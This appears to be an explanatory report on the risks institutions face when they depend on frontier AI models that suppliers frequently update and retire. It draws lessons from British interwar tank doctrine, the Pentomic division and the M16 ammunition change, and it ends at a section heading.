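# Risks of institutions becoming dependent on rapidly changing frontier AI systems

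## What it means for an institution to depend on a changing AI system

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Governments, armed forces and companies use them to draft documents, search records, write software, sort cases and analyse intelligence. Developers replace the models every few months, and most institutions that use them have no say over when. An institution depends on such a system when it could not do a task acceptably in the time it has if the system disappeared or changed.

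Which models count as frontier models changes from month to month. In November 2026, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the firm's index for comparing models. A model that falls in the ranking still works exactly as before, but its maker will soon want the computers it runs on for a newer model.

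### How institutions reach a model

Few institutions hold a frontier model on their own machines. The supplier keeps the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and customers send requests and receive answers. Some send requests straight to the supplier's servers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one organisation's software call another's. Many go through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Public bodies with sensitive data often use a government cloud, a separate set of data centres that the cloud company runs to official security rules. Others buy a product, such as a database or a case-management tool, from a contractor that has built a model into it.

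When an institution loses access to a model depends on which company provides that access. The retirement dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* apply only to the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages on its cloud have separate schedules. A contractor can also set its own date. Snowflake, whose customers store and analyse data on its platform, scheduled the end of Claude Opus 4 for 1 May 2026 in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026*, six weeks before Anthropic's date of 15 June. Any query that still named the model would then fail. Make, which sells workflow automation, gave a similar warning in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*. Customers whose workflows called Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 had to choose a replacement or those workflows would stop.

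Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers, partly protect institutions from losing a model they depend on. Snowflake stopped offering two of them, OpenAI's OSS 120B and OSS 20B, on the same day as Claude Opus 4. Customers with suitable hardware and staff could have kept running the OpenAI models elsewhere with the same parameters, but no customer could do this with Opus 4 once Anthropic had retired it. Customers with neither the hardware nor the staff were in much the same position as the Opus 4 users.

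Dawson, Denford and Desouza report in *Federal AI Spending in 2026* that established firms such as Palantir, MITRE and Booz Allen Hamilton dominate the total value of US federal AI contracts, and none of those three develops frontier models. An agency that buys from them may be two or three companies away from the one that decides to change the model.

### Versions, updates and retirement

A model version is one fixed release of a model, and its behaviour may differ from that of the release before or after it. Suppliers commonly mark versions with a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. A customer that writes a dated name into its software has pinned that version and keeps using it until the supplier retires it. Suppliers also offer undated names, and the customer has to find out which version each one refers to. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer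 asked whether the name gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated version closed, and if so, which model it would refer to. OpenAI lists both names for shutdown on 11 December 2026, so software that uses either after that date will produce an error. If the undated name had stayed in use and pointed to a newer model, the software would have kept running with a model the customer had never tested.

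A silent update is a change to a model, or to the system that serves it, that the supplier does not tell customers about beforehand. Pinning protects against only some silent updates, because a supplier can change the software around a model without changing its parameters. Suppliers also routinely make announced changes to this software. For example, in its API version of 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which developers had used to control how much a model's answers vary, and requests that include it now return an error.

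A supplier retires a model version when it stops offering it. Anthropic first marks the model as deprecated, meaning it still works but has an end date and a recommended successor, and gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. For example, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and did so on 30 November. Requests to that model now fail. The company emails customers who use a model through its own API, but advises those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Anthropic explained in an update on Claude Opus 3 that it retires models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in line with the number it serves.

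OpenAI promises more notice, with at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires it to move faster. In practice, some models get less. OpenAI told customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 October 2026 that the models would shut down on 14 January 2027, three months later. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. When the forum thread above was written up, OpenAI recommended replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5, but by mid-November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer that had started testing GPT-5.5 early would have been testing a model that was no longer OpenAI's first recommendation.

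Both companies tell customers to test the replacement before they move to it. Customers usually do this with a regression test, a fixed set of tasks they run on each new version to find what has become worse. Assurance also requires independent testing that shows a system does what its supplier claims under stated conditions. Both kinds of evidence describe the version tested and lose much of their value when that version is replaced.

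### Telling use from dependence

An institution can use an AI system without depending on it. It depends on the system for a task when that task would be disrupted if the system disappeared or started behaving differently tomorrow.

If a lawyer uses a model to tidy a memo and the model becomes unavailable, the lawyer tidies it by hand and loses a few minutes. If a claims office sends every incoming form through a model and has moved its sorting clerks to other work, the same outage leaves it with a backlog by the evening. If the model still works but starts to missort one type of claim, nothing alerts the office, which may find out from complaints some weeks later. Changes in a model's behavior therefore deserve as much attention as outages, which contingency plans tend to concentrate on.

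How often people use an AI system is a poor measure of how much an institution depends on it. A claims office could run every form through a model and still depend on it very little if it had a fallback, meaning another system or trained people able to take over the task. A finance team that uses a model only once a quarter depends on it heavily if nobody on the staff can still prepare that quarter's filing without it. Dependence also varies with how soon the work is due. Losing the system for a week is harmless for a report due in the spring but serious for a payroll due on Friday.

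Switching cost is the money, time and performance an institution loses by moving from one system to another. Lock-in occurs when this cost is so high that the institution stays with a supplier it would otherwise leave. An institution may not notice that it is locked in until it has a reason to leave.

### The costs of adopting early and the exposures that follow

An institution that adopts an AI system before the product or its own staff are ready has to retrain people, integrate the system and cope with its unreliability. Staff need to learn the system's limits as well as how to operate it. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, a proposal for judging when military AI is fit to field, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that operators of automated systems have both trusted them blindly and rejected sound advice from them. Browne and Bailey would not call a system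 ready until its users know its limits.

Integration means connecting the system to the institution's records, permissions and procedures. Some customers also fine-tune a model, giving it extra training on their own examples. That work is tied to one version of the model. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned models built on it. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers will be unable to start new jobs on its self-serve fine-tuning platform, so they will not be able to use it to recreate their fine-tuned model on a successor.

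When an AI system is unreliable, the institution has to deal with its mistakes and do the checking needed to catch them. Language models can produce plausible falsehoods without warning, and a system that does well on familiar material can fail on unfamiliar cases that nobody thought to test. Together, the mistakes and the checking help explain the adoption dip, the fall in output or quality after a new system arrives and before its users and processes adjust.

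Dependence brings a different set of risks. The supplier may change the system. The supplier may also withdraw access for commercial or safety reasons, a government may order it withdrawn, or either party may end it in a contract dispute. And the institution's staff may lose the skills they would need to take over the work. General surveys offer only hints about this last risk. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a Gallup report, finds that frequent users of AI spend less time searching and writing than before, while most notice no change in mental effort. Less practice could weaken those skills, but the finding does not measure loss of skill.

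Adopting an AI system takes the most work at the start, and the work should ease as people learn. The risks of depending on it start small and grow as staff, data and procedures settle around the system. Each new version brings back part of the early work, because staff have to rewrite prompts, repeat tests and unlearn habits. If versions change often, an institution may face this work repeatedly while also carrying the risks of long-term dependence.

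Like earlier technology that institutions bought, from rifles to accounting software, frontier AI needs trained users, revised procedures and ongoing support from its supplier. But with frontier AI, the supplier can change or withdraw the product remotely after the sale, and no one, including the supplier, can fully predict how a new version will behave.

Existing methods for judging readiness are poorly suited to AI systems that change. The US Department of Defense has long graded new equipment on Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles observed) to 9 (system proven in operation). Browne and Bailey object that the scale was designed for hardware. Mechanical systems usually fail in predictable and repeatable ways, whereas an AI component can reach level 7, a prototype working in an operational setting, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They add that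 a system ready at deployment can become "un-ready" later, as retraining or new conditions change its performance. They therefore want readiness assessments to include governance, such as version control, a fallback, and contract terms that let the military inspect and update the model. They discuss narrow AI in combat systems, such as target recognition. The concern is stronger for a general-purpose model on a supplier's servers, because the user may not learn that the system has changed.

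### How widely institutions use AI, and how fast it changes

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports Census Bureau data, via Goldman Sachs, showing that 25.0% of American establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share using AI is above 60%. The overall share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Changes to the survey question make part of this trend hard to interpret. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question from producing goods or services to any business function. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, found that since 19 October 2026 an executive order has required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence", with AI given as the former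 name.

Other measures are higher, mostly because they count different things. Most businesses are small, and large firms use more AI. Willison's averages from the same survey reach 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026.

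AI use is widespread, but most of it probably involves little dependence. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms use AI, that executives average 1.5 hours a week with it, and that nine in ten report no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) describes a study with Gallup in which 28% of American employees use AI at least weekly. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a tracker in which 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in May 2026, though it accounted for only 6.3% of working hours. However, none of these figures measures what would happen if the system went away, and an average over a whole economy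 would hardly reflect a single office that could not function without its model.

Federal spending has grown much faster than business use. US agencies had committed $675 million to AI contracts in 2024 and $7.2 billion in 2026, according to Dawson and colleagues. The potential value of those contracts, if agencies take up every option, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion, and the Department of Defense holds 98.9% of it. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (2026), by Denford, Dawson and Desouza, counts 1,743 contracts across 28 of 441 agencies. The totals cover all kinds of AI, so they are an upper limit on agencies' contract spending on frontier models.

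AI companies released and replaced models quickly in the autumn of 2026. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis counted it as the company's fourth in seven weeks. It also replaced Gemini 4 Argon in Google's Gemini app (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026). Anthropic sets a new model's earliest retirement date about a year after its release, so its list of retirement dates also indicates when each model came out: Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, Haiku 5.5 on 7 October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

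A newer version is usually better on average, but it may not be better at a particular task. Neon scored one point higher than its predecessor, Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's overall index and cost about 17% less per task. On GDP.pdf, one of the firm's tests of visual reasoning, Neon scored 33.4% at its "high" effort setting but 28.0% at the more expensive top setting, slightly below Carbon's 28.4%. A customer who upgraded and chose the top setting would not have gotten better results on that kind of work.

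Developers retire older versions almost as fast as they release new ones. Claude Opus 4.1, whose name includes the date 5 August 2025, was retired on 5 August 2026. An institution that took three months to test and approve it could have used it for nine months, the last two after its retirement had been announced.

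## British armoured brigades, 1919 to 1942: a new capability that displaced proven ones

An institution that adopts a new system often cuts the older way of doing the work to free resources for it. Between the two world wars, the British army formed brigades almost entirely of tanks and let its skill at combining tanks, infantry and artillery decay. It then lost a series of battles to a German force that had kept that skill. Kuo (2021), in *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation*, uses the case to argue that innovation can weaken an armed force, a possibility most research on the subject leaves out. Kuo, of the US Naval War College, published the argument in *International Security* in 2022 as "Dangerous Changes".

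### How an innovation can do harm

Kuo defines innovation as creating a new capability in peacetime, meaning a new way of organising, equipping and using forces for a mission. Some of the money and people for it come from older capabilities, which have usually been proven in war. The service gains only if the new capability is worth more in combat than what it gives up, and nobody can measure either value well in peacetime.

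The problem starts when a service's resources fall short of its commitments, the missions the state assigns to it. If either commitments grow or resources shrink, Kuo calls the gap an "undermatch", which a service can usually handle with gradual change. If both happen at once, the result is a "wicked mismatch". Politicians would lose support if they closed the gap by giving up commitments or spending more, but they lose very little by backing a new capability that promises to do more with less.

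Officers who doubt that their service can do its job listen to radical proposals they would normally reject. They read thin evidence generously because they need the proposal to work. They also hurry, and dismiss colleagues who defend older methods, though those colleagues are the most likely to find the flaws. The service cuts its older capabilities to pay for the new one before anyone has shown that it works. When war comes, the new capability falls short, the enemy exploits the gaps, and commanders have to bring back the older methods during the fighting.

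### Why Britain chose all-tank brigades

After 1918 the British Empire covered about a quarter of the world's land, up from a fifth before the war. The army had to police it, contain an insurgency in Ireland and help guarantee Germany's borders with France and Belgium under the Locarno Treaty. Its strength fell from 3.5 million men to 800,000 within a year of the armistice, and to 350,000 the year after. In August 1919 the cabinet told the armed services to budget as if the empire would fight no great war for ten years, and from 1928 it renewed that assumption daily. The government dropped the rule in 1932, but most of the rearmament money then went to the air force and the navy.

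By 1918 the British army had learned to attack with all its arms together. Artillery silenced the enemy's guns and laid a moving curtain of shells, and infantry and tanks advanced behind it. This worked, but it was difficult and took a great many men. Two officers, J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, instead proposed fast tank formations that would drive around the enemy and wreck its headquarters and supply lines. Liddell Hart wrote that the tank would "swallow the infantryman, the field artilleryman, the engineer and signaller". Fuller reckoned that one such division would be worth at least four existing ones. Supporters also recommended tanks for colonial campaigns and for breaking up riots at home.

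The army tried the idea in exercises, with poor results. In 1927 an Experimental Mechanized Force set out to take a piece of high ground against an infantry division and a horsed cavalry brigade, but the infantry marched overnight and got there first. In 1928 the same division, with some tanks, armoured cars and extra artillery, fought the mechanised force to a standstill. In 1934 a larger Mobile Force had three days to break through an unmechanised division and destroy its supply and command centres. The defenders got behind it, blocked its retreat with mines and anti-tank guns, and won.

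Tank supporters concluded that they needed more tanks. Liddell Hart argued that the 1928 force had suffered from mixing armoured and unarmoured vehicles. Sir George Milne, the head of the army, had already told the 1927 force that it was working on "absolutely the right lines". After the 1934 defeat, the Royal Tank Corps blamed the Mobile Force's commander, George Lindsay, who had wanted tanks inside a division with infantry and artillery. The army followed his rival Percy Hobart, who preferred an independent tank brigade with very few other units attached.

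The exercises were weak evidence in either direction. The mechanised units lacked suitable vehicles, and a single experimental medium tank could cost more than a year's budget for tank experiments. The general who directed the 1928 exercises had planned them to expose the force's limits. The 1934 result was especially hard to interpret because the losing side was the mixed force. Liddell Hart also fairly objected that umpires used cheap flags to represent more anti-tank guns than a real division could have bought.

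But the critics were relying on experience. German guns had destroyed British tanks in the First World War, and the newer tanks still broke down constantly. When the army sent a mobile force to Egypt during the Abyssinian crisis of the mid-1930s, so many tracks broke that it was nicknamed the "Mobile Farce". None of this changed the army's direction. Its last pre-war design for an armoured division had one infantry battalion. The army later raised the number to four because of its wartime experience.

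### What Germany kept

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks. But the army's leaders had one main task, to defend the homeland and eventually overturn the treaty, and their governments shared that aim. Germany began rearming secretly in 1927, and from 1933 Hitler gave the army far more money.

German generals considered two radical schemes and dropped both. The first was a small professional army that would strike before its enemies could mobilise, which they came to think unrealistic after France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923. They dropped the second, a guerrilla war to delay an invader, because it failed in exercises between 1927 and 1929. In Britain, failed exercises had barely slowed the all-tank brigade.

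The German army instead added tanks and radios to the methods it had used at the end of the First World War. Its armoured (panzer) divisions trained tanks, infantry, artillery and engineers to fight together. When they met enemy tanks, German tank crews were supposed to pull back and draw them onto hidden anti-tank guns rather than rely mainly on their own tanks. Even so, the divisions turned out to have too many tanks for their infantry. Most of the army still moved on foot, by rail or with horses, and Tuck (2023), drawing on Kuo, notes that it used more horses in the Second World War than the British army had in the First.

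### The Desert War

Kuo tests the theory on the fighting in Libya and Egypt between February 1941, when Erwin Rommel's Afrika Korps began arriving, and November 1942, when American landings complicated the case. Britain had the advantage on paper. Its forces began almost every battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery than their opponents, and the open desert suited fast tanks better than most of Europe did. Germany had better anti-tank guns, but British field artillery could have suppressed them.

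In the spring of 1941 Rommel drove the British out of Libya except for the besieged port of Tobruk. Operations Brevity in May and Battleaxe in June failed to reach the port, with heavy tank losses. QRH Museum's *Operation Battleaxe 15th 17th June 1941*, a regimental account, describes how planners sent the armoured division's Support Group to guard a flank, leaving the tanks without its support. On the coast, at Halfaya Pass, mines stopped some of the heavily armoured Matilda tanks, and others came within range of concealed 88mm guns. Slow infantry tanks destroyed or damaged 50 of the 15th Panzer Division's 80 tanks in one morning. But the 7th Armoured Brigade, with faster cruiser tanks, was badly weakened after making the kind of outflanking move that interwar theorists had recommended.

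Kuo attributes most of the British tank losses in this period to anti-tank guns. German crews pushed the guns well forward and lured British tanks towards them. Rommel saved his tanks for easier targets such as supply columns, headquarters and infantry on foot. British armour repeatedly charged the guns with little covering fire, because its infantry and artillery were in the rear, holding positions or clearing up. Mechanical breakdowns, which the critics had also warned about, caused further losses.

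The doctrine also weakened the infantry, whose commanders had learned to think of the tank as the main defence against other tanks. In Operation Crusader, from 18 November to 30 December 1941, infantry divisions demanded tanks nearby for protection and would not move until the tank battle was under way. The British had many more tanks, but spread them out to meet these demands. They relieved Tobruk, but with armour losses that Kuo judges unacceptable. Rommel soon attacked again, and at Gazala, between 26 May and 21 June 1942, he forced another retreat and took Tobruk. Claude Auchinleck, the British commander-in-chief, partly blamed armoured units' failure to work closely with infantry and artillery.

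At the First Battle of El Alamein in July 1942, British infantry seized its objectives in night attacks, but the tanks and guns meant to join it got lost, met enemy posts that the infantry had bypassed, or never set off. German tanks counterattacked at dawn and destroyed whole brigades. But British defence was already improving. On the first day of the battle, an infantry brigade with artillery and nine heavy tanks blunted Rommel's advance, and on the second, concentrated artillery fire pinned his troops down. At Alam Halfa, from 30 August, British tanks and anti-tank guns hid in the folds of a ridge and held their fire until the panzers were within 300 yards, and more than 100 field guns then supported them. Rommel withdrew after two days.

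Bernard Montgomery, who had replaced Auchinleck, spent most of the next two months retraining the Eighth Army. Infantry divisions rehearsed assaults at full scale, armoured divisions trained as whole divisions instead of separate brigades, and the artillery revived methods from 1918. The opening bombardment of the Second Battle of El Alamein, on 23 October, destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns. Montgomery had predicted 10 to 12 days of fighting and told the medical services to prepare for 13,000 casualties. The battle lasted 12 days, and the Eighth Army lost 13,110 men killed, wounded or missing.

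Kuo considers this recovery the best evidence that the all-tank doctrine had done the damage, because performance improved as commanders abandoned it. Retraining doesn't explain all of the improvement, since by October 1942 the Eighth Army also had new American Sherman tanks and Rommel was short of fuel. But British defensive fighting had already improved in July, before the Shermans arrived, and British forces had outnumbered their opponents in most of the battles they lost.

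### Other explanations, and what two countries can show

Kuo considers several rival explanations. Lack of money seems insufficient. An army that can afford few tanks learns little about using them, but the German army had even less practice and developed much of its doctrine with dummy tanks. By August 1939 Britain was also producing more tanks each month than Germany. Technology cannot explain the difference either, because both armies had access to much the same machines. Britain's strategic culture favoured the navy, which should have meant an army that changed little, but the British army changed a great deal. Rommel's skill does not explain the British recovery, because he was in command during most of the British defeats and during his own later ones.

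Organisational culture is harder to dismiss as a cause. Other historians have blamed loyalty to the regiment, an amateur officer class and a cavalry attached to its horses. Kuo replies that the War Office had weakened regimental loyalties well before 1914, that nearly all senior officers accepted mechanisation, and that most cavalry officers wanted it to succeed once the army had decided on it. This is good evidence that culture did not stop the army from adopting tanks, but weaker evidence that it played no part in the poor cooperation between tank crews and infantry, the failure that lost battles.

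Kuo treats only the British case as a direct test. The German case shows that an army without a wicked mismatch can innovate more carefully, but Kuo does not predict that it will. Comparing the two helps to rule out causes that both countries shared, but it cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from that of other differences, such as Germany's single main theatre and its large increase in funding after 1933. The classification of the cases is also open to dispute. In the 1920s the German army was tiny, had no tanks and faced France and Poland, which looks much like a wicked mismatch. Kuo classifies it as an undermatch because its leaders expected the restrictions to end and were not in a professional crisis. This is reasonable, but it depends on how officers saw their position, and it is an easier judgement to make when one already knows which army fought better.

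Kuo's dissertation, *Military Magic*, adds a comparison of how the US Navy and US Air Force prepared for strategic air warfare before the Korean War, and another of two US Army reorganisations between 1952 and 1965. Magula's June 2026 dissertation, *The Innovation Gamble*, explains some of the same history differently. It finds that whether armed forces keep or reverse an innovation depends on how they manage the change. Services that tested a concept rigorously before committing to it, and that coordinated equipment, organisation and tactics, tended to keep their innovations. Magula reports that this pattern held in all eight cases, including British and German armour.

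The two accounts could both be right, since a service in a wicked mismatch has the strongest reasons to skip testing or ignore the results. But they lead to different advice. If the mismatch is decisive, an institution should be most suspicious of a new system when it is short of money and overcommitted. If management is decisive, good tests can protect even an institution in that position. The British case is a reason for caution about relying on tests, because the army ran them and then explained the results away.

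### Why armed forces overrate new technology

Shortage is only one source of overconfidence. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, describes others that would affect even a well-funded service. People who want a technology to work accept good news about it on weaker evidence than bad news. Planners estimate from the best case and neglect how similar projects turned out. The US military's "can-do" ethos makes warnings sound defeatist. Programme managers competing for money have a strong incentive to sound hopeful, and Lin notes that outsiders cannot tell whether they are sincere.

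Lin's examples include the US Navy's rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force. Officials called it revolutionary, but the Navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million on it over 15 years, partly because the barrels wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. In the early 1970s American leaders expected a long monopoly on missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads, but the Soviet Union soon built such warheads too and put them on larger missiles. The British tank enthusiasts had likewise underestimated how the enemy would respond.

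Lin does not conclude that armed forces should avoid new technology. People tend to overestimate its effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, a pattern known as Amara's Law. GPS had official critics in 1977, and its portable receivers weighed eight kilograms at the start of the 1991 Gulf War, but the US military now depends on it almost everywhere. Lin's evidence is a list of well-known disappointments, which cannot show how often optimism turns out to be wrong.

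Lin reports mixed results for military AI. An Air Force system analyses maintenance data from more than 3,000 aircraft to predict which parts will fail. An experimental missile-recognition program, trained on a single missile viewed at an angle, worked only about 25% of the time on images of several missiles viewed from nearly overhead, and reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. Lin recommends independent technical reviews, increasing spending only as a system is shown to work, and running more small trials in the units that will use it.

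### The Pentomic Army and the case against reorganising around AI

In the 1950s the US Army reorganised itself for nuclear war. President Eisenhower's "New Look" defence policy relied heavily on nuclear weapons, and the Army created the Pentomic division by replacing the regiments in each division with five smaller battle groups that could spread out to survive a nuclear strike. *A Tale of Two Armies*, a dissertation on the division's origins, puts the episode at less than ten years and its implementation at about five. It notes two usual explanations: the Army was trying and failing to find a way to fight on a nuclear battlefield, or it wanted money and prestige while competing with the other services. The second explanation resembles the pressures that Kuo and Lin describe.

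*The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) uses the episode to argue against redesigning the US military around AI. Plummer is a former Army officer and defence official who works at Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. In Plummer's account, tactical nuclear weapons proved politically unusable, the battle groups were too small for long fighting, and their command posts were too scattered to direct it, so the Army had given up core fighting ability for a war that never came. But no division ever fought under the Pentomic design, so the evidence against it comes from peacetime experience and the Army's decision to abandon it.

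Plummer thinks leaders should reorganise around AI only if they have extraordinary confidence that it is transformative and reliable in war, and that nobody had such confidence in December 2025. Language models made things up, and marines hidden in a cardboard box had once approached an autonomous weapon undetected. Success in business was weak evidence that AI would work in war, because companies have clean data and no enemy trying to deceive them. Plummer wanted the Pentagon to modernise its computer systems first and to require independent teams to try to break any AI system before it helps to select or attack targets. Plummer also wanted the services to test AI in the field and put off new force structures until operators trust it. Advocates of rapid adoption reply that delay is the greater danger.

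Part of Plummer's case is out of date, because developers have replaced the language models of December 2025 several times and the newer ones are far more capable. The point about enemies holds up better, since an opponent will keep looking for ways to deceive whatever system is in use.

The tank is a weaker precedent for Plummer's argument than the Pentomic division, because tanks did become decisive in land warfare and the Eighth Army kept using them after it dropped the all-tank doctrine. Fuller and Liddell Hart correctly predicted that the tank would matter, but they wrongly thought it could do without other arms. The British army would hardly have done better against Rommel if it had held back from tanks. Its mistake was to strip out the infantry and artillery that covered the tank's weaknesses.

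An office can make the same mistake with AI without formally reorganising. Plummer recommends using AI now for intelligence analysis, logistics and administration, where the gains are proven. But in this kind of work, an institution can also gradually lose the older capability through individual staffing decisions.

The comparison with tanks fails in other ways too. The British army owned its tanks, and tanks were destroyed in 1941 because of the same weaknesses that critics had identified in the 1920s. A supplier's model may have different weaknesses in its next version, which would also change which human skills are worth keeping. An institution can, however, learn about a model much sooner. British officers did not find out until the war how all-tank brigades would do against a real enemy. An office that uses a model every day can compare the model's output with its staff's work within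 weeks, provided it has kept staff who can do that work.

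## The M16 rifle in Vietnam: a change made after testing

By 1963 the US Army had encouraging test results for the M16 rifle, but most of the ammunition it then sent to Vietnam contained a different gunpowder from the one used in the tests. By late 1966 soldiers there were reporting that their rifles jammed. A House subcommittee under Richard Ichord investigated and set out 31 findings in the House Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Special Subcommittee on the M-16 Rifle Program* (1967). The US Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968), which draws on more than 3,500 documents, answers those findings one by one. Both reports criticise the way the Army changed the ammunition, but they disagree about how much of the jamming the new powder caused.

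### How the rifle works

A cartridge is a brass case full of powder, with a bullet in its mouth and a primer, or small igniter, in its base. It sits in the chamber, the rear end of the barrel, with a locked bolt behind it. When the firing pin hits the primer, the powder burns and the gas drives the bullet forward. A small hole partway along the barrel, called the gas port, lets some of that gas into a tube that leads back to the bolt carrier, the heavy sliding part that holds the bolt.

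The gas throws the carrier backwards, which unlocks the bolt. A claw on the bolt, the extractor, pulls the empty case out of the chamber, and the ejector flicks it clear of the rifle. The carrier then hits the buffer, a weighted cushion, and a spring pushes it forward again. On the way, the bolt pushes a new cartridge out of the magazine and into the chamber, then locks. In automatic fire, the cycle repeats for as long as the soldier holds down the trigger. The cyclic rate is the number of shots this would produce in a minute, and the Army's specification allowed no more than 850.

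If the gas pushes too weakly, the carrier may not travel far enough back to pick up the next cartridge. If it pushes too hard, the carrier moves too fast and can bounce as it closes, so that the firing pin strikes too lightly to set off the primer. The powder strongly affects this force because different powders produce different pressures at the port.

### How the powder changed

Eugene Stoner of Armalite designed the rifle, first called the AR15, in the late 1950s. Remington made the rifle's early cartridges with IMR 4475, a DuPont powder of small chopped tubes, and specified a bullet speed of 3,250 feet per second and a chamber pressure of no more than 52,000 pounds per square inch. According to the U.S. Army's *Ammunition Development Program* (1968), an appendix to the panel's report, these requirements caused no trouble when the Army bought 600,000 rounds in 1963. In early 1964 the Army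 wanted 150 million, and DuPont said its powder could not meet both requirements. The Army's project manager thought the makers had filled the small order from the best of several batches.

Olin Mathieson offered WC 846, a "ball" powder with roughly spherical grains, and guaranteed that it would meet the specification. Olin could start loading cartridges immediately, while DuPont needed eight weeks to produce its alternative. Army engineers test-fired the candidate powders at Aberdeen Proving Ground between 17 March and 10 April 1964, but they did not measure the cyclic rate. During those weeks a representative of Colt, the rifle's manufacturer, told the committee coordinating the programme that ball powder pushed the rate above the limit. The Army approved ball powder anyway, along with a new DuPont powder, and in June it gave Colt a waiver to deliver rifles that fired up to 900 rounds a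 minute.

An earlier change, to the rifle's chamber, had already caused trouble. In 1963 the Air Force found cartridges with blown primers, and others that left their bullets in the barrel during unloading. Stoner had ordered a slightly different chamber for the Colt rifles, and nobody had told Remington, which was still testing its ammunition in a chamber with the original dimensions. Colt went back to those dimensions and put new barrels on the rifles it had already made.

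Colt test-fired every rifle before delivery, but with DuPont powder. The subcommittee found that Colt had told the Army that more than half the rifles would fail the cyclic-rate test if Colt had to test with both powders. By September 1966, troops in Vietnam had used about 99 million rounds, 89 million of them with ball powder. The U.S. Army panel agreed with the subcommittee on all these points, but rejected the charge that officials' failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence", because it found no evidence of wilful neglect.

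### What the new powder did

Engineers at Frankford Arsenal, an Army ammunition laboratory, reported their comparison of the two types of powder in February 1966. Ball powder produced less pressure in the chamber but more at the gas port, so it drove the carrier harder. Rifles using it fired faster, malfunctioned more often and collected more fouling, the residue from burnt powder.

In the Army's small-arms trials of 1965 and 1966, the M16's cyclic rate approached 960 rounds per minute. In the main reliability test it had 20.56 stoppages per 1,000 rounds, against 4.76 for the M14, which it later replaced. A Colt automatic rifle that was almost the same weapon but had a heavier buffer had 1.38. The trials used very few rifles of each type, and one faulty M16 distorted several of the results, but the comparison pointed clearly to the speed of the bolt carrier as the cause.

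The panel also followed each kind of malfunction through a decade of tests. It warned that this was not "hard" data, because conditions and reporting varied so much. The table shows whether each rate rose or fell after the Army changed the powder, and then after it made its two main repairs.

| Malfunction | Ball powder (1964) | New buffer (from December 1966) | Chrome-plated chamber (from September 1967) |
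|---|---|---|---|
| Empty case sticks in the chamber (failure to extract) | Fell sharply | Rose slightly | Fell |
| Cartridge does not fire | Rose sharply | Fell sharply | Rose slightly |
| Empty case does not leave the rifle (failure to eject) | Rose | Fell | Rose slightly |
| Next cartridge does not enter the chamber (failure to feed) | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Bolt does not stay open after the last round | Rose | Fell | Rose slightly |

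Failure to extract was the malfunction soldiers feared most. They could clear most others by hand in a moment, but a stuck case usually had to be pushed out with a cleaning rod down the barrel. In tests this failure became rarer with ball powder, probably because the stronger push helped to pull the case free. The panel therefore agreed with the subcommittee that ball powder was the main cause of malfunctions only if they were all counted equally, not if they were weighted by severity. It blamed the stuck cases on dirty or corroded chambers, worn extractors and weak extractor springs.

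This is a fair correction to the simple account in which the powder ruined a good rifle, because the early AR15 was not especially reliable. In tests up to 1962 it malfunctioned 14.3 times per 1,000 rounds, though improvements had cut this to 3.0 by the time of the Army's comparison in 1962 and 1963. But the panel's evidence on stuck cases came mostly from tests in temperate or artificial conditions. Only two of the roughly 250 tests that the Army and other agencies had run on the M16 took place in a tropical climate. In Vietnam, heat and damp corroded the chambers, and a Marine Corps inspection found about 65% of its rifles unserviceable because of pitting. Hardly any of the tests could have shown whether extra fouling made sticking worse in a corroded chamber.

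### Cleaning kits and training

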